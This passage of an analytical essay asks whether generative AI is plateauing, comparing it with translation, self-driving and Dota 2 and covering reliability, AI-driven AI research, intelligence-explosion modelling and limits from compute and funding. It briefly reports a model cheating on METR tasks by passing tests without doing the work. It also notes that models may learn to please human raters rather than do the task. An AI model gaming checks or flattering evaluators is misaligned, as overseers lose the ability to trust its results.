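The mathematical results of 2026 do not show whether generative AI has slowed either. A model that solves a famous problem may have failed on many others of similar difficulty, and a count of successes leaves out those failures.

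### Errors in long tasks

Errors in long tasks are the best documented of the persistent failures over time, and they are clearly becoming less frequent on tests. METR's 80% time horizon grew about twelvefold in the 14 months to April 2026, so models must be failing less often on tasks of any given length.

AI performance on ordinary work seems to have improved more slowly. The OpenAI figures that Naam cites are the only series here from real jobs, and they cover four months at one company. The failure rate there is probably falling, but how fast is uncertain.

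Nobody knows much about how AI performs when it has to succeed more reliably. Marcus objected in May 2026 that METR's best-known figures require only a 50% success rate, and that there was no data at 95% or 99%. He was right that those are the levels that matter for unsupervised work.

Reliability has therefore improved where people have tracked it, but less than capability has. The weak version of the plateau argument still holds, since models that can solve long-standing open problems in mathematics still guess at facts and sometimes fail when instructions are reworded. But its supporters have not yet shown that these failures have stopped becoming rarer. To show that, they would need a record like Waymo's for crashes, with the same failure counted in the same way every year.

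## How far does generative AI resemble the three cases?

Generative AI most resembles self-driving when it has to act alone and nobody can catch its mistakes in time. But in much of its current work, a person or a program can check the result before anyone relies on it. When a program can check the result, developers can also use that program to train the next model.

### The features that shaped each outcome

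| Feature | Translation | Driving | Dota 2 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad error | Usually small, sometimes serious | Injury or death | A lost game | Anything from a clumsy sentence to a data breach |
| Can a person check the output first? | Yes, if they know both languages | No | No | Often |
| Can a program tell whether the system succeeded? | Roughly | Partly | Yes | In mathematics and much programming |
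| Range of uses | One | One | One | Very wide |
| Dependence on vehicles and permits | Neither | Both | Neither | Neither, for most uses |
| Investment | Continued | Continued at Waymo, ended at several rivals | Ended by choice | Growing |

Driverless cars came late because they had to be right the first time, whereas a chatbot's user can throw away a bad answer. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, checking an AI draft takes 12 minutes, and the user redoes every draft that fails. If p is the share of drafts that pass, the average job takes 12 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes. That is 42 minutes when half the drafts pass, 18 minutes at 90% and 12.6 minutes at 99%. A model can therefore save a lot of time long before it is reliable, which suggests that generative AI differs from the driving case. But users can save the 12 minutes of checking only if they trust the model enough to skip it, and then the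 model needs the same kind of reliability as a driverless car.

Checking only a system's answers can also lead people to trust it too much. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training data.

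Automatic verification makes generative AI more like Dota 2, where the result of each game gave the training program a score. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning could bring language models to expert reliability "given the right feedback loop". At the time, this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which suggests that fast progress can continue where a program can check the answer.

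In *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 post on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman pointed out that tasks with clear answers that need little background are the easiest both to test AI on and to train it on. People test AI on the bar exam rather than on practising law, so they see it at its best.

Generative AI's wide range of uses could both help and hinder its progress. A self-driving car that can't cope with roadworks earns nothing as a taxi, however well it handles empty streets. A language model can earn money from summaries and computer code while it is still bad at other tasks, and that money helps pay for further work. But a system with many uses will also meet more kinds of rare situation. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly came first in a test of robot control with 42 simulated tasks. It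 did well when a task required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements.

A generative AI developer can give every customer an improved model on the same day, and most uses need no permit. Waymo has to build cars, map cities and satisfy regulators. This suggests that generative AI will be adopted faster than self-driving cars, though regulated work such as medicine may be an exception.

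Investment in generative AI has continued, whereas OpenAI stopped working on Dota 2 once the game had served its purpose. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That growth is also a weakness, because it depends on continued funding.

### Writing software with tests and driving in traffic

Suppose an AI agent has to add a feature to a program, and engineers have written automatic tests for it. The agent writes some code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct, attempts are independent and the tests catch every mistake, the chance of getting a correct version within k attempts is

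1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. Retrying cuts the failure rate about 500-fold without any improvement in the model.

Real attempts aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and no number of retries would have helped with those. Tests also miss mistakes. If wrong code has a chance e of passing, the share of accepted code that is wrong is

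(1 − p) × e / (p + (1 − p) × e)

If p is 50% and e is 2%, about 2% of accepted code is wrong, however many attempts the agent makes. Raising p to 90% would cut that to about 0.2%, and so would using tests that let through a tenth as many mistakes. Engineers can therefore make the agent's output more reliable by improving either the model or the tests.

Sutskever gave Patel an example of a failure that tests can catch. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug. An agent that ran a test for each bug would reject both versions. It might still fail to find a correct one, but the user wouldn't receive broken code.

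A car entering a junction gets only one attempt. If its software wrongly predicts what other road users will do, a dangerous path can look safe. A trip without a crash doesn't prove that the car drove well, because it may have avoided a crash by luck.

Serious failures are also too rare to learn from quickly. Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. By contrast, a coding agent that fails half its attempts produces a failure to learn from every two attempts on average, using little computing power. Simulating dangerous situations helps, but simulations can mislead when their assumptions are wrong. *Understanding Robots* describes a warehouse robot whose makers assumed in simulation that workers would always walk to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't always do so, and this small error had a huge effect on the robot's performance.

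After fixing a program, engineers can rerun all the old tests in minutes, while a self-driving car company has to drive many more miles to test a fix.

Some programming is closer to driving, because tests may not cover security and an agent that deletes a customer's only copy of some records can't try again. Models can also learn to pass tests without doing the job, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks it was given.

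Other work has no ready-made test, although a model can sometimes make one. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. Fable built a system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. A weaker model may have cost less, but Fable had also made a way to check its own work.

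### Three arguments for resemblance

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the existing approach would go very far. He was more doubtful in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn, since teenagers already have a sense of how well they are doing. Reasoning models usually get a score only after a long attempt.

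Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who does very well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He suspected that developers make the problem worse by designing training around the tests on which they want a new model to do well.

This is the best reason to think that language models share a weakness with driving software. It resembles Marcus's argument about unfamiliar situations, but Sutskever did not conclude that progress would stop. He said that making models a hundred times larger would help but not transform everything, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. He believed models could learn to generalise better because people already do. He had an interest in that view because he headed a company that is relying on new ideas.

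Training aimed at tests can't explain all of the progress since then. Nobody could have trained the models of 2026 on the answers to open mathematical problems, because the answers weren't known. But models can practise on an enormous number of mathematical problems with checkable answers, so their success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well they generalise to other kinds of work.

Newman argues that solving part of a problem reveals how much is left. Besides driving, Second Thoughts gives the example of cancer. Researchers first needed drugs that attacked cancer cells, then found that a drug could work for one patient and fail for another, and realised that cancer was many diseases. Newman later compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving fast but with a very long way to go. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), he recalled computer-graphics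 films that looked real to him until the next year's films showed what they had lacked.

In 2024, Newman listed jobs that nobody could yet hand to an AI, including writing a tightly plotted novel, helping a struggling team and managing a class of eight-year-olds. One reader objected that several of these depended on access rather than intelligence, since an AI with a team's emails and messages might diagnose its problems quite well. The objection is fair for some of the jobs, but it doesn't apply to writing the novel.

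The argument gives no reason to expect slower progress, and Newman said that AI had not plateaued. The argument is also hard to test, since one can always suppose that more undiscovered work lies ahead. In driving, Waymo got through enough of that work to open a service in 14 cities.

Raffel takes an economic comparison from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. Airliners got steadily faster and larger until Boeing developed the 747 in about 1965, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Supersonic planes were loud and expensive, and halving Atlantic crossing times wasn't worth the cost. Raffel suggests that language models may likewise become good enough for most users, who ask for things like taco recipes and don't need a model that can settle a famous conjecture.

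The costs make this plausible. Raffel, citing Epoch AI, says training costs grow roughly fivefold a year. But Epoch AI's current fivefold figure is for growth in computing power, and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so costs would rise about 3.4-fold a year. Raffel also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At those rates, a developer that spends $10 billion on training today would need to spend about $110 billion two years from now to stay on the trend. By then, a rival could match today's model for less than $600 million.

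Many customers would then have little reason to pay for the newest model. The comparison with airliners is weaker for research, where a slightly better model might find a drug or a proof that the previous one could not. Progress could therefore continue even if most users stopped noticing it. If it did stop, the cause would be more like what ended the Dota 2 project than a technical limit.

### Three reasons to expect a different course

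Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, writes that no known law limits language models in the way that physics prevents anyone from reaching the Moon with taller towers or better hot-air balloons. People have named things that models would never do, and models have since done many of them. Carlini also expected, in about 2021, that a model trained to predict text would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

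He therefore asked sceptics to name in advance an achievement that would change their minds. The last barrier he could think of was creating new knowledge, and models did this in 2026 when they solved open problems in mathematics.

Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, still believed that something fundamental would eventually get in the way of progress, but had no idea what. He thought AI could become better than experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, but that it could also plateau. The lack of a known ceiling is a good argument against being certain of a plateau, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

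The sources of progress are also more varied than in the three cases. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods (algorithmic progress) rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan says public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

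Kaplan also compares pretraining loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses figures from his article, as listed in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text almost equally well, but reinforcement learning made the later ones much more capable. GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored below both o1 and o3.

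Epoch AI disagrees about the balance and says that scale is the dominant factor in AI progress. Scale and methods are hard to separate because some methods work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of neural network. At about 10¹⁵ training operations, switching from the LSTM to the transformer helped as much as a sixfold increase in computing power. At 10¹⁷ it helped as much as a 28-fold increase, and the researchers extrapolated to about 91-fold at the scale Google used in 2017. Without more computing power, the transformer would have seemed far less important. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

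The third difference is that generative AI now does some of the research that improves it, whereas Waymo's cars don't help design better cars. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimates that since August Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken part in more than 90%.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the reason for Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but both could be roughly right. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole project would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

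METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This limit would matter because research also involves choosing which questions to ask.

A smaller METR experiment, from July 2026, had more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain cost them about $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement. The best models were better value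 than people only on budgets of up to about $3,300. Anthropic's internal models are newer, so this result may already understate what AI can contribute.

### Tadepalli's model of self-sustaining progress

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. The model starts with a common equation from the economics of growth:

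dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. Because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, λ can be less than 1. The constant β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If R stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress can sustain itself only if better AI increases research output quickly enough to offset that fall.

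Better AI can increase research output by doing a larger share of research tasks (coverage, which Tadepalli calls capability) or by getting more work out of each unit of computing power (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit output. Coverage gains without efficiency gains spread the same computing power over more tasks.

Tadepalli derives a ratio for each, and progress sustains itself only if both are above 1:

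efficiency ratio = g_E / g_R = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

coverage ratio = (k × s × g_H) / ((1 − σ) × g_R) ≈ 3.5

The g terms are annual growth rates on a logarithmic scale. g_E is the rate for efficiency, g_R for research staff, and g_H for METR's time horizon. g_H is 1.93, and about 46% of that growth came from better software, so s is 0.46. The constant σ, set at 0.61, measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

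Finally, k describes how quickly longer tasks become rarer. Tadepalli used 96 of METR's tasks to estimate k at 1.31, which means each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

The coverage ratio is well above 1, but the efficiency ratio is only just above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the process needs a gain of at least 2 times to continue.

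Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, only the coverage ratio in 37%, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is a share of simulations, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree.

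Efficiency growth affects the result most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth passed, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Epoch AI also finds that progress in AI software is very fast, but estimates of its speed are extremely uncertain.

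The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to run experiments and train new models, and a shortage for either could slow progress. Its efficiency estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. If methods such as the transformer help mainly at larger scale, efficiency would probably grow more slowly with fixed computing power, and fewer than 49% of the simulations would pass.

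The other 51% don't imply a plateau either. They correspond to progress that gradually slows if staff and computing power stay fixed, but in reality both are growing. Tadepalli's result is therefore evidence about whether runaway progress is possible, and only indirectly about whether progress will stop. Ajeya Cotra's headline claim in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, also depends on the acceleration compounding.

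### What could still cause a plateau

Computing power is the easiest limit to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power has been growing faster than the world total because they have been taking a larger share, but a group with half the total can double its share only once. After that, its computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips and data centres.

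Energy and construction affect that supply. Epoch AI finds that companies need about two years to build a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An electricity shortage would at first delay larger training runs rather than end them, though a long enough delay would look like a plateau.

A shortage of money would also slow progress before stopping it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year better chips multiply computing power per dollar by about 1.5, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms provide a further threefold gain. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. If investment stopped growing, effective computing power would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, though that estimate is optimistic if better algorithms depend on larger scale.

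Funding can fall quickly, too. Carlini points out that NASA received 0.1% of the US federal budget in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and then its share of the budget halved within about five years. Someone who extrapolated from the mid-1960s would have expected a base on the Moon. Unlike NASA, generative AI has paying customers, but its revenue has to keep up with spending that multiplies every year.

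The returns on that spending may also shrink. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported some years ago that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. It projected that a billion dollars would raise the share to only 80%, and a trillion dollars to 90%. But people had already beaten those figures by using existing models more inventively, so the projection was a poor guide to what AI could do.

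Good training text is finite, as Sutskever said, and models can learn from practice instead only where their attempts can be scored. The shortage will therefore probably last longest in subjects without clear answers. Genewein and colleagues think the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

Developers or governments might also slow AI on purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A deliberate slowdown like this would not be evidence that the technology had reached its limits.

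The most likely plateau is a partial one, limited to skills whose results are hard to check. Lee notes that in real workplaces one task often depends on others, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. Such work gives reinforcement learning no reliable score to train on. Human ratings can substitute, but they are slow to collect, and a model may learn to please the raters instead of doing the work well. Models could therefore keep getting better at proving theorems and writing code while barely improving at plotting a novel or running a team.
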